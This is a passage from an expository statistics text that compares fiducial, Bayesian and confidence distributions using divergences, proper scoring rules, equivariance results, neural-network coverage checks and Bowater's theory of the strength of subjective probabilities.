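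The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over draws from the first distribution:

D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ)) dθ

For two normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, this is

ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²)/(2σ_Q²) − ½

The divergence at x = 2 is −0.35 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.15 with the fiducial distribution first and 0.35 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.60 with the posterior first. The first figure is larger because the fiducial distribution gives substantial probability to values that have almost none under the posterior. At θ = 3, for example, the fiducial density is 23 times the posterior density.

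The order can decide which of two candidates is closer to a target. Suppose the target is N(0,1), one candidate has half its standard deviation, and the other has twice. The table also includes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability along the θ axis to turn one distribution into the other. Its usual quadratic form equals √((μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)²) for two normal distributions.

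| Measure | Candidate half as wide | Candidate twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Kullback–Leibler, target first | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Kullback–Leibler, candidate first | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Wasserstein | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Fiducial inference for counts can give two distributions for the same data. For s heads in n tosses, starting from the probability of at most s heads gives beta(s + 1, n − s), while starting from the probability of fewer than s gives beta(s, n − s + 1). Veronese and Melilli recommend the geometric mean of the two densities, rescaled to integrate to one, because it minimises the sum of its divergences from them. The result, beta(s + ½, n − s + ½), is also the posterior for the Jeffreys prior. The geometric mean minimises the sum when the compromise is the first argument of each divergence, but the ordinary average of the densities does so when the compromise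 is the second. Veronese and Melilli add that the two compromises usually differ little in practice.

### Why the distances shrink in large samples

If n meter readings average 2, the fiducial distribution is N(2, 1/n) and the posterior for an N(0, 1) prior is N(2n/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)). The two quickly become hard to tell apart as n grows.

| Number of readings | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler, fiducial first |
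|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why this happens so widely. It requires a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, positive Fisher information, and enough information in large samples to distinguish the true value from others. The prior density must also be continuous and positive at the true value. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution tends to zero as the sample grows. With a single parameter, the normal distribution has its centre at the maximum likelihood estimate and variance 1/(nI(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Fiducial and confidence distributions that use the data efficiently generally approach the same normal distribution. Credible intervals therefore have approximately correct coverage,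 and the choice of method makes little difference. (A confidence distribution based on the first reading alone never gets close, however many readings follow.)

Many of the hard cases break one of these conditions. If a voltage cannot be negative and its true value is zero, the true value is on the boundary and the posterior does not become normal. Stein's example has as many unknown voltages as readings. The theorem usually fails when the unknown is a whole curve. If the model is wrong, the posterior can still become normal, but its variance may be wrong, so its intervals need not have the stated coverage. A satellite operator with a few noisy tracking measurements has too little data for the large-sample result to apply. The distance between methods therefore matters mainly when there is little data or the conditions fail.

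### The missing target

A total variation distance of 0.46 shows that the fiducial distribution and the posterior disagree, but not which is right. To judge that, we would need to measure both against a reference distribution, and there is no agreement on what it should be. Choosing the posterior for the N(0,1) prior puts the posterior at distance zero by definition, and choosing the confidence distribution does the same for the fiducial distribution. Fraser asked how to evaluate posteriors when the two approaches disagree, and used coverage rather than a distance.

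We can also measure a candidate's distance from the true value θ, treated as a distribution with all its probability on one point. The total variation distance is 1 for every candidate with a density, so it can't rank them. The Wasserstein distance does vary, but it can be smaller for a candidate that understates the uncertainty. Its square is the average of (θ′ − θ)² over values θ′ drawn from the candidate, which equals the candidate's variance plus the squared error of its mean. Averaged over readings, this is 2 for the fiducial distribution N(x,1) but only 1 for a report that puts all its probability on x, as if the meter had no error.

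Veronese and Melilli use this measure, which they call confidence risk, as a second argument for the geometric mean. For n tosses, its risk is lower than that of the ordinary average by 1/(4(n + 1)(n + 2)), whatever the chance of heads. The two distributions have the same mean, so the whole difference comes from the geometric mean's smaller variance. Since a smaller variance always lowers this measure, the result is weak evidence that the narrower distribution is better.

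### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule avoids this defect if it is proper. Suppose someone believes that θ has the distribution G and has to report a distribution F. The rule is proper if reporting F = G minimizes the expected penalty under G, and strictly proper if no other report does. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) develops the theory for rewards, where higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature uses penalties, where lower is better. All the scores below are penalties.

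The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the reported density at the true value:

−ln f(θ)

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the reported distribution function F instead:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ θ})² dz

Here 1{z ≥ θ} is 0 for z below the true value θ and 1 from there on, so it is the distribution function that someone who knew θ exactly would report. If the report is a single value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and θ. The CRPS also works for distributions that put positive probability on one point, such as a confidence distribution with much of its confidence on a satellite distance of exactly zero, whereas the logarithmic score needs a density.

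If the reading is 2 and the true voltage is 1, the logarithmic penalty is 1.42 for the fiducial distribution and 0.57 for the posterior. If the true voltage is 3 instead, the penalty is still 1.42 for the fiducial distribution but 4.57 for the posterior.

The two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence can also be understood through scores. If θ has the distribution G, reporting F instead of G raises the expected logarithmic penalty by D(G‖F). A Bayesian who believes the posterior N(1, 1/2) therefore expects the penalty to be 0.60 higher, on average, if they report the fiducial distribution N(2, 1) instead. A fiducialist who believes N(2, 1) expects it to be 1.15 higher if they report the posterior. Neither can use their calculation to persuade the other, because each assumes that their own distribution is correct.

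Total variation has no such interpretation. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1985 result by Robert Nau, which implies that no proper score always ranks reports by their total variation distance from the true distribution.

### The running example at each voltage

We can drop both sets of beliefs and average the penalty over repeated readings at a fixed θ, as one does for coverage. For the fiducial distribution N(x,1), the expected logarithmic penalty is

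½ ln(2π) + ½ E(θ − x)² = 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.419

at every θ. For the posterior N(x/2, 1/2), it is

½ ln(π) + E(θ − x/2)² = 0.572 + 1/4 + θ²/4 = 0.822 + θ²/4

because x/2 has variance 1/4 and is on average θ/2 away from the true value.

| True θ | Logarithmic, posterior | Logarithmic, fiducial | CRPS, posterior | CRPS, fiducial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
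| 2 | 1.82 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 1.42 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4.82 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 0.56 |

The posterior has the lower logarithmic penalty when θ is within about 1.54 of zero, and the fiducial distribution does elsewhere. With the CRPS, the limit is about 1.59. The two scores differ more at large voltages, where the posterior's logarithmic penalty grows with the square of θ but its CRPS only in proportion to θ.

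As with coverage, the result is a function of θ, and neither distribution is better at every θ. But we can judge coverage at each θ against the stated level, which is fixed, while we can interpret a penalty of 1.42 only by comparing it with another penalty.

Scores also depend on the quantity being scored, and a distribution that scores better for all the parameters together can score worse for a quantity computed from them. Suppose that 1,000 voltages are all equal to 1 and we score each analyst's joint distribution for the whole list. The expected logarithmic penalty is 1,072 for the posterior with an N(0,1) prior on each voltage and 1,419 for the fiducial distribution, so the posterior scores better. If we score only the distributions for the sum of the voltages, the expected penalty is about 254 for the posterior and 4.9 for the fiducial distribution.

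### Weights on the parameter act as a prior

To pick an overall winner, we have to combine the penalties at different voltages. The obvious way is to take a weighted average, but the result depends on the weights.

| Weights on the true voltage | Logarithmic, posterior | Logarithmic, fiducial | CRPS, posterior | CRPS, fiducial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 1.07 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.6 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
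| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 25.82 | 1.42 | 3.65 | 0.56 |

In the middle row, the two scores even pick different winners with the same weights.

The weights act as a prior. If they form a proper distribution π, averaging over them is the same as drawing θ from π, as in a calibration check. A strictly proper score then has its lowest average when the report is the posterior for π, so the choice of weights determines which report scores best.

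One could compare worst cases instead. The posterior's penalty has no upper limit, whereas the fiducial distribution's is always 1.419, and no method can have a lower worst case than that. If the voltages came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², even the best possible report would have an average penalty of

1.419 − ½ ln(1 + 1/τ²)

which gets as close to 1.419 as we like when τ is large. This is a real argument for the fiducial distribution when any voltage is possible. However, it gives full importance to voltages of a million. If the equipment cannot produce more than 1.5 volts in either direction, the posterior has the lower penalty at every possible voltage.

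### Optimality under invariant loss

We can also avoid weights by restricting which methods we compare. In *Fiducial theory and optimal inference*, Taraldsen and Lindqvist proved an optimality result for fiducial distributions under three main conditions, which are easiest to see for the meter.

1. A group of transformations connects all members of the model. Here the transformations are shifts. Adding c to the reading gives it the distribution it would have if the voltage were c higher, and exactly one shift leads from any voltage to any other.
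2. The loss is invariant, so it stays the same if we shift the true voltage and the chosen action by the same amount. Squared error has this property.
3. The rule is equivariant, so adding c to the reading adds c to the action.

Under these conditions, an equivariant rule has the same expected loss at every θ, and this equals its average loss over the fiducial distribution. If some feature of the data, such as the distance between two readings, stays the same under all the transformations, the expected loss is taken conditional on that feature. The best equivariant rule, if one exists, is therefore the one that minimises the average fiducial loss.

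The proof is short for a single reading x. An equivariant estimate must have the form x + c. Its error is x + c − θ = e + c, where e is the meter's error. If we instead fix x and draw a fiducial value θ* = x − e, the error is x + c − θ*, which is again e + c. The two errors have the same distribution, so the average loss is the same in both cases.

The action can also be a whole distribution. The logarithmic score and the CRPS are invariant under shifts, and an equivariant report has a fixed shape that moves with the reading x. Under either score, the best shape is that of N(0,1), so the best equivariant report is N(x,1). Its expected logarithmic penalty is 1.419, the lowest that any equivariant report can achieve.

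For the mean lifetime of light bulbs, the transformations are changes of scale. If the observed lifetimes are 4 and 6 months, the best equivariant estimate of the mean is 6.6 months when the loss is the squared difference between logarithms, and 3.3 months when the loss is the squared error relative to the true mean. Both estimates come from the same fiducial distribution, so the user must still choose a loss to apply the theorem.

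The conditions limit what the theorem can settle. Condition 3 excludes the posterior N(x/2, 1/2), because its mean moves only half a unit when the reading moves one unit. Someone with real information about the voltages will not accept that exclusion. Coin tossing has too little symmetry for the theorem to apply, because the only available transformation swaps heads and tails. Where a right Haar prior exists, its posterior is the fiducial distribution, so the theorem equally supports a Bayesian who uses that prior. The theorem adds something new where no such prior exists, for example when the unknown is a signal with infinitely many components.

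Even under these conditions, "optimal" means only best among equivariant rules. With three or more voltages, the readings are the best equivariant estimates under total squared error, but other estimates have a lower expected error whatever the true voltages are. If 1,000 true voltages are all 1, the readings have an expected total squared error of 1,000. Multiplying every reading by 1 − 998/Q, where Q is the sum of the squared readings, reduces this to about 500. Taraldsen and Lindqvist say that equivariance can be an absolute requirement in physics, but that giving it up for more precise estimates can be natural in other applications.

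*Deriving posterior distributions for a location parameter* (1984) found the same pattern for a distance, the squared difference between the reported density and the density of the posterior under an unknown prior. Among reports that shift with the data, the flat-prior posterior is the closest to this target. With one or two parameters, no other report is at least as close for every prior and closer for some. With three or more, a report can get closer by keeping the shape of the flat-prior posterior and moving its centre to a better estimate.

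### Neural networks and coverage checks

Physicists increasingly use neural networks to compute posteriors for models whose likelihoods have no usable formula. They draw parameter values from a prior, simulate data for each value, and train a network to turn data into a distribution for the parameter. The correct output is the posterior for that prior and simulator, even if nobody can calculate it exactly. Checking whether a network's output matches that posterior is easier than choosing between a Bayesian and a fiducial distribution, but coverage checks can still miss serious errors.

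Such checks are now routine. *The joint wavelet ℓ1-norm matches neural compression for tomographic weak-lensing inference* (2026), which studies how gravity distorts the images of galaxies, reports how tightly the data constrain the parameters only if the checks are passed. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes them as tests specifically for an undertrained network. The test cases come from the same prior and simulator as the training cases, so the checks cannot reveal an unsuitable prior or an unrealistic simulator.

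Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, trained networks to estimate how far the matter ripples of the early universe departed from a normal distribution. The networks used two summaries of simulated universes, the power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale, and the bispectrum, which captures patterns that involve three waves at once. They passed simulation-based calibration checking and a second test, which measures coverage for regions around randomly chosen reference points. (Software that returns the prior passes this second test too, unless the reference points depend on the data.)

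Alokda and colleagues then applied the networks to 1,000 simulated universes in which the true value was zero. Using both summaries should usually give a narrower posterior than using either one. The joint posterior was at least as narrow as the narrower of the two separate posteriors in 84.3% of cases with a conventional likelihood calculation, but in only 6.7% with the network tuned by the coverage tests and 19.8% with a network tuned by its training loss. The first network's 68% intervals from both summaries contained the true value 62% of the time, compared with 71% for the likelihood method. The network's intervals were also wider on average, so their centres were probably less accurate.

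Two distances disagreed in the same study. With the two summaries combined, the network tuned by its training loss was closer to the likelihood result by Wasserstein distance but further from it by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The likelihood result is only an approximation, because it assumes that the summaries are normally distributed. The power spectrum passed all six of the study's normality tests, but the combined summaries passed only one. The exact size of the network's error is therefore uncertain, but the approximation hardly explains why adding data so often made the network's posterior wider.

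Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust parameter inference for Taiji via time-frequency contrastive learning and normalizing flows*, reach a similar conclusion for a planned space-based gravitational-wave detector. Their evidence comes from a simplified experiment with artificial errors, not from errors made by their own network. They drew true values from N(0,1) and compared them with normal distributions whose mean or variance they had changed. A range of these distorted distributions passed a standard test for uniform ranks, whereas the CRPS was lowest close to the correct mean and variance. A large enough sample would reveal a distortion that is the same in every case, so the experiment mainly shows that the coverage test is weak in samples of limited size.

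A network can also learn too little from the data. In *Simulation-based population inference of LISA's Galactic binaries*, Srinivasan, Barausse and colleagues (2025) estimated properties of the Galaxy's double white dwarfs from simulated gravitational-wave data. When they gave the network only the signal's strength and not its phase, the posteriors for the Galaxy's dimensions roughly matched the prior.

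*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports uniform ranks. Draws that ignore the data could produce these too, so the paper also checks how closely the posterior means follow the true values, and finds median correlations between 0.94 and 1.00. A proper score can also expose draws that ignore the data. In the running example, with true voltages from N(0,1), always returning the prior gives an average CRPS of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the posterior. Everyone who uses such a network has already accepted the simulation prior, so nobody needs to argue about the weights.

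## Similarity to the outcome of a known chance experiment

A probability of 0.7 for a statement meets Bowater's criterion if a person feels about as sure of the statement as they would of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Coverage and calibration instead compare probabilities with frequencies, and scores compare probabilities with the true value.

*Multivariate subjective fiducial inference* (Bowater, 2018) uses this comparison to distinguish between probabilities of the same size. Suppose someone gives probability 0.7 both to the re-election of a first-term US president in three years' time and to a spun wheel stopping in a red sector that covers 70% of its area. The wheel feels much more like the urn, because both are standard physical experiments, while the election depends on influences that are vague and hard to weigh. Bowater calls this resemblance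 the probability's strength, and a probability can be weak or strong whether it is large or small.

### From similarity to strength

The similarity S(A, B) is how alike a person finds their confidence that A will occur and their confidence that B will occur. It need not be a number. For any three events A, B and C, the person decides whether S(A, B) is greater than S(A, C), less than it, or neither. Bowater writes "neither" as an equality, so an equality can mean either a tie or that the person can't decide. The person need not compare S(A, B) with S(C, D) when the two pairs have no event in common.

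The reference events come from an experiment such as drawing one of k numbered balls. The outcomes are equally likely if, for any two sets of balls of the same size, the person's confidence that the drawn ball is in one set is as similar to their confidence that it is in the other as it is to itself. This defines "equally likely" without using probability. The reference event R(λ) is that the drawn ball is among the first λk, which has chance λ. A spun wheel provides a reference event for every λ between 0 and 1.

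The probability of a single event E is the λ for which R(λ) is most similar to E. One can find it by raising λ until R(λ) no longer seems less likely than E. When the likelihood of E is hard to judge, as with an election result, a range of λ may fit equally well, and the probabilities of E and its opposite may not add up to one. Bowater therefore also develops a version that keeps ordinary additive distributions and uses strength to describe how well they fit.

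For a distribution F and a level λ, F[λ] is the collection of all events to which F gives probability λ. For N(2,1) and λ = 0.5, it includes θ < 2, θ > 2, θ between 1.33 and 2.67, and infinitely many other events. If F represents the person's knowledge well, their confidence in each of these should resemble their confidence in R(0.5).

F is internally stronger than another distribution G for the same variable if its worst-fitting event fits better:

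min S(A, R(λ)) over A in F[λ] > min S(A, R(λ)) over A in G[λ]

This is a rule for building a distribution. For example, a political analyst who has given probabilities to five candidates for governor will usually find that one or two of those probabilities cause the worst fits. The analyst adjusts them and repeats the process until the fits stop improving. If several final distributions are equally good, Bowater recommends trying the analysis with each.

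External strength is for comparing finished distributions, which may concern different variables. F is externally stronger than G if even its worst-fitting event fits better than G's best-fitting one:

min S(A, R(λ)) over A in F[λ] > max S(A, R(λ)) over A in G[λ]

Similarities may depend on how the person reasons about the events, so Bowater specifies the allowed methods of reasoning on each side and takes the highest value any of them gives.

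Bowater derives two selection rules from this. If two methods produce different distributions for the same variable, we should choose the externally stronger distribution, allowing all relevant reasoning on both sides. If two methods lead to the same distribution, the better justification is the one whose lowest similarity exceeds the other's highest.

### Two urns

Suppose one urn contains 100 red and blue balls in an unknown ratio, and another contains exactly 50 of each. A person may give red a probability of 0.5 for both urns. At λ = 0.5, each distribution's collection contains two events, red and blue. A draw from the second urn is a known chance experiment, so its events resemble R(0.5) as closely as possible. Most people would find the first urn's events less similar to R(0.5), so the second urn's distribution is externally stronger.

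Red and blue each have probability 0.5, so for λ = 0.7 Bowater adds an independent spin of a wheel. One event is "red, or blue with the wheel stopping in the first 40% of its circumference", which has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The other event swaps the colours. Under the definition, the wheel can split only one outcome. Otherwise we could take 70% of the red cases and 70% of the blue ones, and the resulting event would depend only on the wheel, so it would resemble R(0.7) perfectly however poor the distribution was.

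*On a Generalized Form of Subjective Probability* (Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja, 2018) uses this example to explain a finding about bets. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known ratio whichever colour wins the prize, and later experiments supported this. No probabilities for the unknown urn can explain both preferences, because each colour would need a probability below one half and the two must sum to one. A preference for the stronger of two equal probabilities explains both.

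The analyst's distribution for the governor's race would probably also be weaker than the one for the known urn. Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja find it hard to predict how it would compare with the one for the unknown urn. Some analysts might rank one above the other, and some might be unable to rank them.

### The argument for a normal mean

Bowater applies the criterion to the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, when little or nothing was known about the mean beforehand. The argument for a single meter reading x = θ + e is as follows.

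1. To use Bayes' theorem, the person represents their ignorance by a wide, symmetric prior with some median m.
2. The choice of m is arbitrary. At λ = 0.5, the prior's events include θ < m and θ > m, and confidence in these hardly resembles confidence in a draw from a half-red urn. The prior is about as weak as a distribution can be.
3. Bayes' theorem only reweights the prior, so Bayesian reasoning cannot make the posterior much stronger. The flat-prior posterior N(x,1) serves as an approximation to posteriors from wide priors, so it is equally weak.
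4. Now suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with seven red and three blue balls and hands it, unseen, to an assistant. The assistant looks at it, seems to smile, and puts it under a cup. If the person has no idea what the smile means, they will still give red a probability of 0.7, and it will feel almost as much like a known chance as before.
5. When nothing was known about θ, seeing the reading is like seeing the smile. The error e therefore keeps the distribution N(0,1), at close to the greatest possible strength.
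6. Given x, each value of e corresponds to exactly one value of θ, so N(x,1) is as strong as the distribution of e.

By the rule for comparing justifications, fiducial reasoning supports N(x,1) far better than Bayesian reasoning does. Bowater argues for these steps in words, and the numerical tests that follow are additions to that argument.

The conclusion applies only when people know almost nothing about the parameter. *Integrated organic inference (IOI)* (Bowater, 2020) recommends Bayes' theorem when they know enough about it to describe their knowledge by a distribution.

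### Whether a posterior inherits the prior's weakness

The prior median is arbitrary, but data can remove most of its effect. The probability that θ < 2 is 0.51 under the prior N(0, 100²) and 0.32 under N(50, 100²). After a reading of 2, it is 0.50 under both posteriors. A Bayesian can cite this agreement as a reason to trust the posterior more than the prior, and this reason requires only Bayes' theorem.

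The urn of unknown composition is a clearer counterexample, because reweighting a weak prior can produce a strong distribution there. Suppose we draw a ball and replace it 100,000 times, and exactly half the draws are red. The likelihood of 50 red balls is then nearly 500 million times that of 49 or 51. Almost any prior over the compositions gives a probability very close to 0.5 that the next ball will be red. This probability was weak before the draws, but now it feels like a known chance. Bowater accepts something similar for a biased coin tossed a million times, where the next toss resembles a random draw from the past tosses, but treats this as reasoning by analogy and not as an application of Bayes' theorem.

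Bowater (2021) gives a better reply in *A revision to the theory of organic fiducial inference*. Someone who knew nothing about θ would have to consider every possible prior, and would generally learn nothing from the resulting posteriors. For example, after a reading of 2, θ is practically certain to be below 2 under the prior N(−1000, 1) and above 2 under N(1000, 1). The agreement between the two wide priors depended on both being nearly flat around the reading.

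A flat-prior Bayesian therefore has to accept inherited weakness unless they can say that values of θ within a few units of the reading were about equally plausible beforehand. But complete ignorance also causes trouble for the fiducial argument. Someone who knows nothing about θ can't rule out that it came from N(−1000, 1), in which case a reading of 2 would mean an error e of about 501, and the reading would be extremely informative about e.

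### Whether a reading is like an unexplained smile

Bayes' theorem can represent uncertainty about how to interpret the smile. If the assistant is twice as likely to smile at a red ball as at a blue one, the probability of red rises from 0.7 to 0.82, and in the opposite case it falls to 0.54. Suppose the smiling rates are 40% for one colour and 20% for the other, and we consider it equally likely that either colour has the higher rate. The average rate is then 30% for both colours, and the probability of red remains 0.7. So a Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by judging the smile equally probable for both colours.

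Unlike with a smile, we know exactly how a reading came about, as the sum of θ and e. What we can learn about e from it depends on what we know about θ. Bowater's 2025 paper on analogies states that, ideally, if we imagine θ as a random draw from a population of possible values, we know nothing about the composition of this population. Otherwise the reading might give us a reason to revise the distribution of e.

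People rarely know that little, but a small amount of knowledge need not matter much. A reading of 2 moves the average error from 0 to only 0.02 with the prior N(0, 100), compared with 1 with the prior N(0, 1). The fiducial distribution is therefore a good approximation when the prior is nearly flat around the reading. The Bayesian needed the same condition, but stated it as a fact about the prior, whereas Bowater states it as a judgement about the error. Some people may find Bowater's judgement easier to make, but it is hard to see why it should be much better supported.

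The remaining disagreement is about what to do with information that nobody can interpret. Bowater keeps the old probability. The possibilistic model would instead allow any probability from 0 to 1 for the statement that θ is above the reading. *The fiducial-Bayes fusion* dismisses such ranges as less than a full inference, because scientists want probabilities and the limits of a range are hard to interpret and hard to choose without being arbitrary. These are practical reasons to want a single number, but they don't show that the old probability still applies.

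The criterion correctly rejects N(x₁, 1) in the earlier example with two readings, which coverage could not do. That distribution has exact coverage although it ignores the second reading. Suppose the readings are 5 and 1. The first error then exceeds the second by exactly 4, so if we otherwise use the fiducial argument, the first error is now N(2, 1/2) and θ is N(3, 1/2). N(5, 1) gives a probability of 0.5 to θ being below 5, but someone who has seen both readings would be over 99% confident of it. Whether θ is below 5 therefore does not resemble a draw from a half-red urn.

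### A voltage that cannot be negative

The comparison with the smile is weakest when θ has a known bound. Suppose the voltage cannot be negative and the meter reads −2. The error is x − θ, so it must be −2 or lower. Before the reading, the probability of an error that low was 2.3%. The reading has ruled out the other 97.7% of the error's distribution, so it is informative about the error.

In *Organic fiducial inference*, Bowater (2019) develops the moderate fiducial argument for such cases. The strong fiducial argument keeps the pivot's whole distribution, while the moderate one removes the values that the data have made impossible and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Here the moderate argument gives N(−2,1) restricted to positive values, which is also the posterior for a flat prior on positive voltages.

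| Reading | Errors ruled out | Their probability before the reading | Fiducial median of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 5 | 0.00003% | 5.00 |
| 2 | above 2 | 2.3% | 2.03 |
| 0 | above 0 | 50% | 0.67 |
| −2 | above −2 | 97.7% | 0.28 |

Bowater admits that the moderate argument is less attractive, because the data change our beliefs about the pivot, but still rates the result as externally very strong. Bowater's justification is that almost everyone accepts rescaling probabilities after some values turn out to be impossible. Glenn Shafer and others have objected, as Bowater mentions, that it matters how we learn that the values are impossible.

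That objection applies to the meter. Suppose an assistant looks at a randomly drawn ball numbered from 1 to 100, and we ask whether the number is at most 2. If the answer is yes, balls 1 and 2 are equally likely. If the assistant instead adds a secret non-negative whole number to the ball's number and announces a total of 2, the ball must still be 1 or 2. But the two are equally likely only if the assistant adds 0 and 1 equally often. If the assistant always adds 0, the ball is certainly 2. The meter is like the second case, because the reading that limits the error is the error plus an unknown voltage. Keeping the relative probabilities of the possible errors therefore means assuming that small and large voltages are equally plausible.

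The strong rating is also hard to reconcile with Fraser's point that this distribution's lower limits are always wrong if the true voltage is zero. After a reading of −2, the distribution gives a 95% probability that θ is above 0.02. Someone who thinks the voltage might well be exactly zero, perhaps because the circuit is off, would not feel 95% sure of this.

Bowater is more cautious about a Poisson rate with a known lower bound, calling the distribution only "externally quite strong", and only if the observed count is above zero and not very small relative to the bound. A reading of −2 for a non-negative voltage seems to need a similar exception.

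### Counts and several parameters

The correspondence between errors and parameter values also fails for counts. Bowater treats the number of heads in 10 tosses as determined by a hidden random number γ, uniform on (0,1). The count is the smallest number z for which the probability of at most z heads exceeds γ. If the 10 tosses give one head, γ = 0.5 is compatible with every chance of heads p from 0.067 to 0.162. We therefore need a further assumption, called a local pre-data function, to spread probability over this range.

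Bowater drew a million values from the fiducial distribution for one head in 10 tosses, first with a flat local function and then with one shaped like the Jeffreys prior. The results were almost the same and close to the Jeffreys posterior. The 2021 revision also multiplies the local function by the likelihood within each range, so that part of the calculation applies Bayes' theorem. Bowater concedes that the local function is weak but considers the final distribution very strong unless the sample is very small or the tosses are all heads or all tails.

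When there are several unknown parameters, Bowater first finds a fiducial distribution for each one as if the others were known, then combines these into a joint distribution. Bowater argues that if each of the individual distributions is very strong, the joint distribution should be too. *Multivariate subjective fiducial inference* concludes that the joint distribution's probabilities should count as almost equivalent to physical probabilities.

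Stein's thousand voltages show that a joint distribution can be weak even when its parts are strong. The distribution N(xᵢ, 1) for each voltage meets Bowater's conditions. But when the squares of the true voltages add up to 1,000, the joint distribution typically gives 95% probability to their sum being above about 2,840, which is false in practically every sample. This event belongs to the joint distribution's collection at λ = 0.95, and external strength depends on the worst event in the collection. Anyone who knows Stein's result will have almost no confidence in the event, so the joint distribution is weak by Bowater's definition.

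### Two distributions for the same parameter

The rule for choosing between distributions also has a mathematical problem. After a reading of 2, both N(2,1) and N(1, 1/2) give probability 0.50 to θ being between 0.955 and 2.38. A person has only one level of confidence in this event, so the event has only one similarity to R(0.5). The lowest similarity for N(2,1) is at most this value, and the highest for N(1, 1/2) is at least this value, so N(2,1) is not externally stronger. By the same reasoning, neither is N(1, 1/2).

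A 1940 theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov implies that any two continuous distributions for the same parameter share such an event at every λ. If we allow the same reasoning for both distributions, we can never use the rule to choose between them.

Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja nevertheless use the rule to choose between distributions. In their example, someone has a notable but vague belief that a normal mean is not very far from a certain value. They compare the posterior that uses this belief with the fiducial distribution that ignores it, allowing both Bayesian and fiducial reasoning for each. They conclude that the fiducial distribution is externally stronger, so it may not be worth using the belief. But if fiducial reasoning makes confidence in the shared event resemble a known chance, it does so whichever distribution the event came from. Their conclusion therefore requires a person to judge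 the same event in two different ways.

One could repair the rule by comparing the lowest similarity on each side, as with internal strength, so that a shared event no longer prevents a choice. The rule for comparing two justifications of one distribution avoids the problem differently, by allowing different reasoning on each side.

### Whose judgement, and at which level

Similarity judgements are personal, so two people with the same data can disagree. Bowater replies that some subjective probabilities are communal, meaning that most people in the same state of knowledge would accept them. A prior probability is usually personal, but Bowater considers a fiducial probability for a normal mean communal because it expresses ignorance in a way that many people would accept. Many Bayesians would say the same of the flat prior, which gives the same probabilities, so agreement on those probabilities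 does not favour either justification.

The ranking may also change with λ. Bowater keeps λ between 0.05 and 0.95 because people judge very likely and very unlikely events badly. Over that range, Bowater expects most rankings to be stable, but not all. The range excludes the levels that matter most in some applications. A satellite operator, for example, acts on collision probabilities well below 1%.

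In the 2018 version of the theory, the ranking could also depend on the reference experiment. Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja list this among four criticisms of an earlier version, without naming the critics. They reply that many reference experiments are interchangeable, such as urns with 10 and 100 balls. They also see the choice as an advantage. A distribution for the governor's race may look weak next to a spun wheel but strong next to an urn of unknown composition, so the urn may be better for explaining the analyst's uncertainty to others. The 2022 definitions allow only known chance experiments, which removes most of this choice.

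### One formula with two ratings

N(x,1) is very strong under fiducial reasoning and very weak under Bayesian reasoning, even though its probabilities are the same in both. Bowater (2025) explains this by arguing that a method is only as good as its analogies, and that methods with different analogies are different methods even if their formulas agree. The Bayesian analogy is between θ and a random draw from a population of known composition, while the fiducial analogy is between the error after the reading and the same error before it.

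A third analogy, which Bowater attributes to Fisher's last book on inference, also leads to N(x,1). It compares the probability that the observed interval contains θ to the proportion of all possible intervals that contain θ. Bowater rejects it in problems with relevant subsets, such as Student's t. If the observed data belong to a set of samples in which the proportion of intervals containing θ is always above, or always below, the stated level, there is no good reason to use that level as the probability that the observed interval contains θ.

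Rating arguments separately makes sense, because a true conclusion can have both good and bad arguments for it. But someone who has to bet on θ needs one level of confidence, whatever arguments led to it. External strength is the highest rating that any allowed reasoning gives a distribution, so a flat-prior Bayesian who accepts the fiducial argument can claim that argument's high rating for the same distribution.

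The difference matters more when it decides which calculations are legitimate. Suppose we give probability 0.4 to θ being exactly zero and use the prior N(0, σ₀²) for all other values. After a reading of 2.576, the posterior probability of zero depends heavily on σ₀:

| σ₀ | Posterior probability that θ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

As σ₀ grows, this probability tends to 1 for any reading, a result known as Bartlett's paradox. Bowater avoids it by averaging the likelihood of the non-zero values over their fiducial distribution instead of their prior. When nothing else is known about these values, the fiducial distribution is N(2.576, 1) and the probability of zero is 0.033.

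After the reading, a Bayesian with a very wide prior has nearly the same distribution for the non-zero values, and averaging the likelihood over it also gives about 0.033. Bowater rejects that calculation because its analogies are incompatible. Someone who accepts all of them should apply Bayes' theorem once to the whole problem, which gives 0.96 when σ₀ is 1,000. This is a fair criticism of the Bayesian version, but the fiducial version shares a problem with it. Both use the reading twice, once to find the distribution and again to average the likelihood over it. *Organic fiducial inference* itself warns against using data twice when choosing a local pre-data function.

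### Testing an analogy

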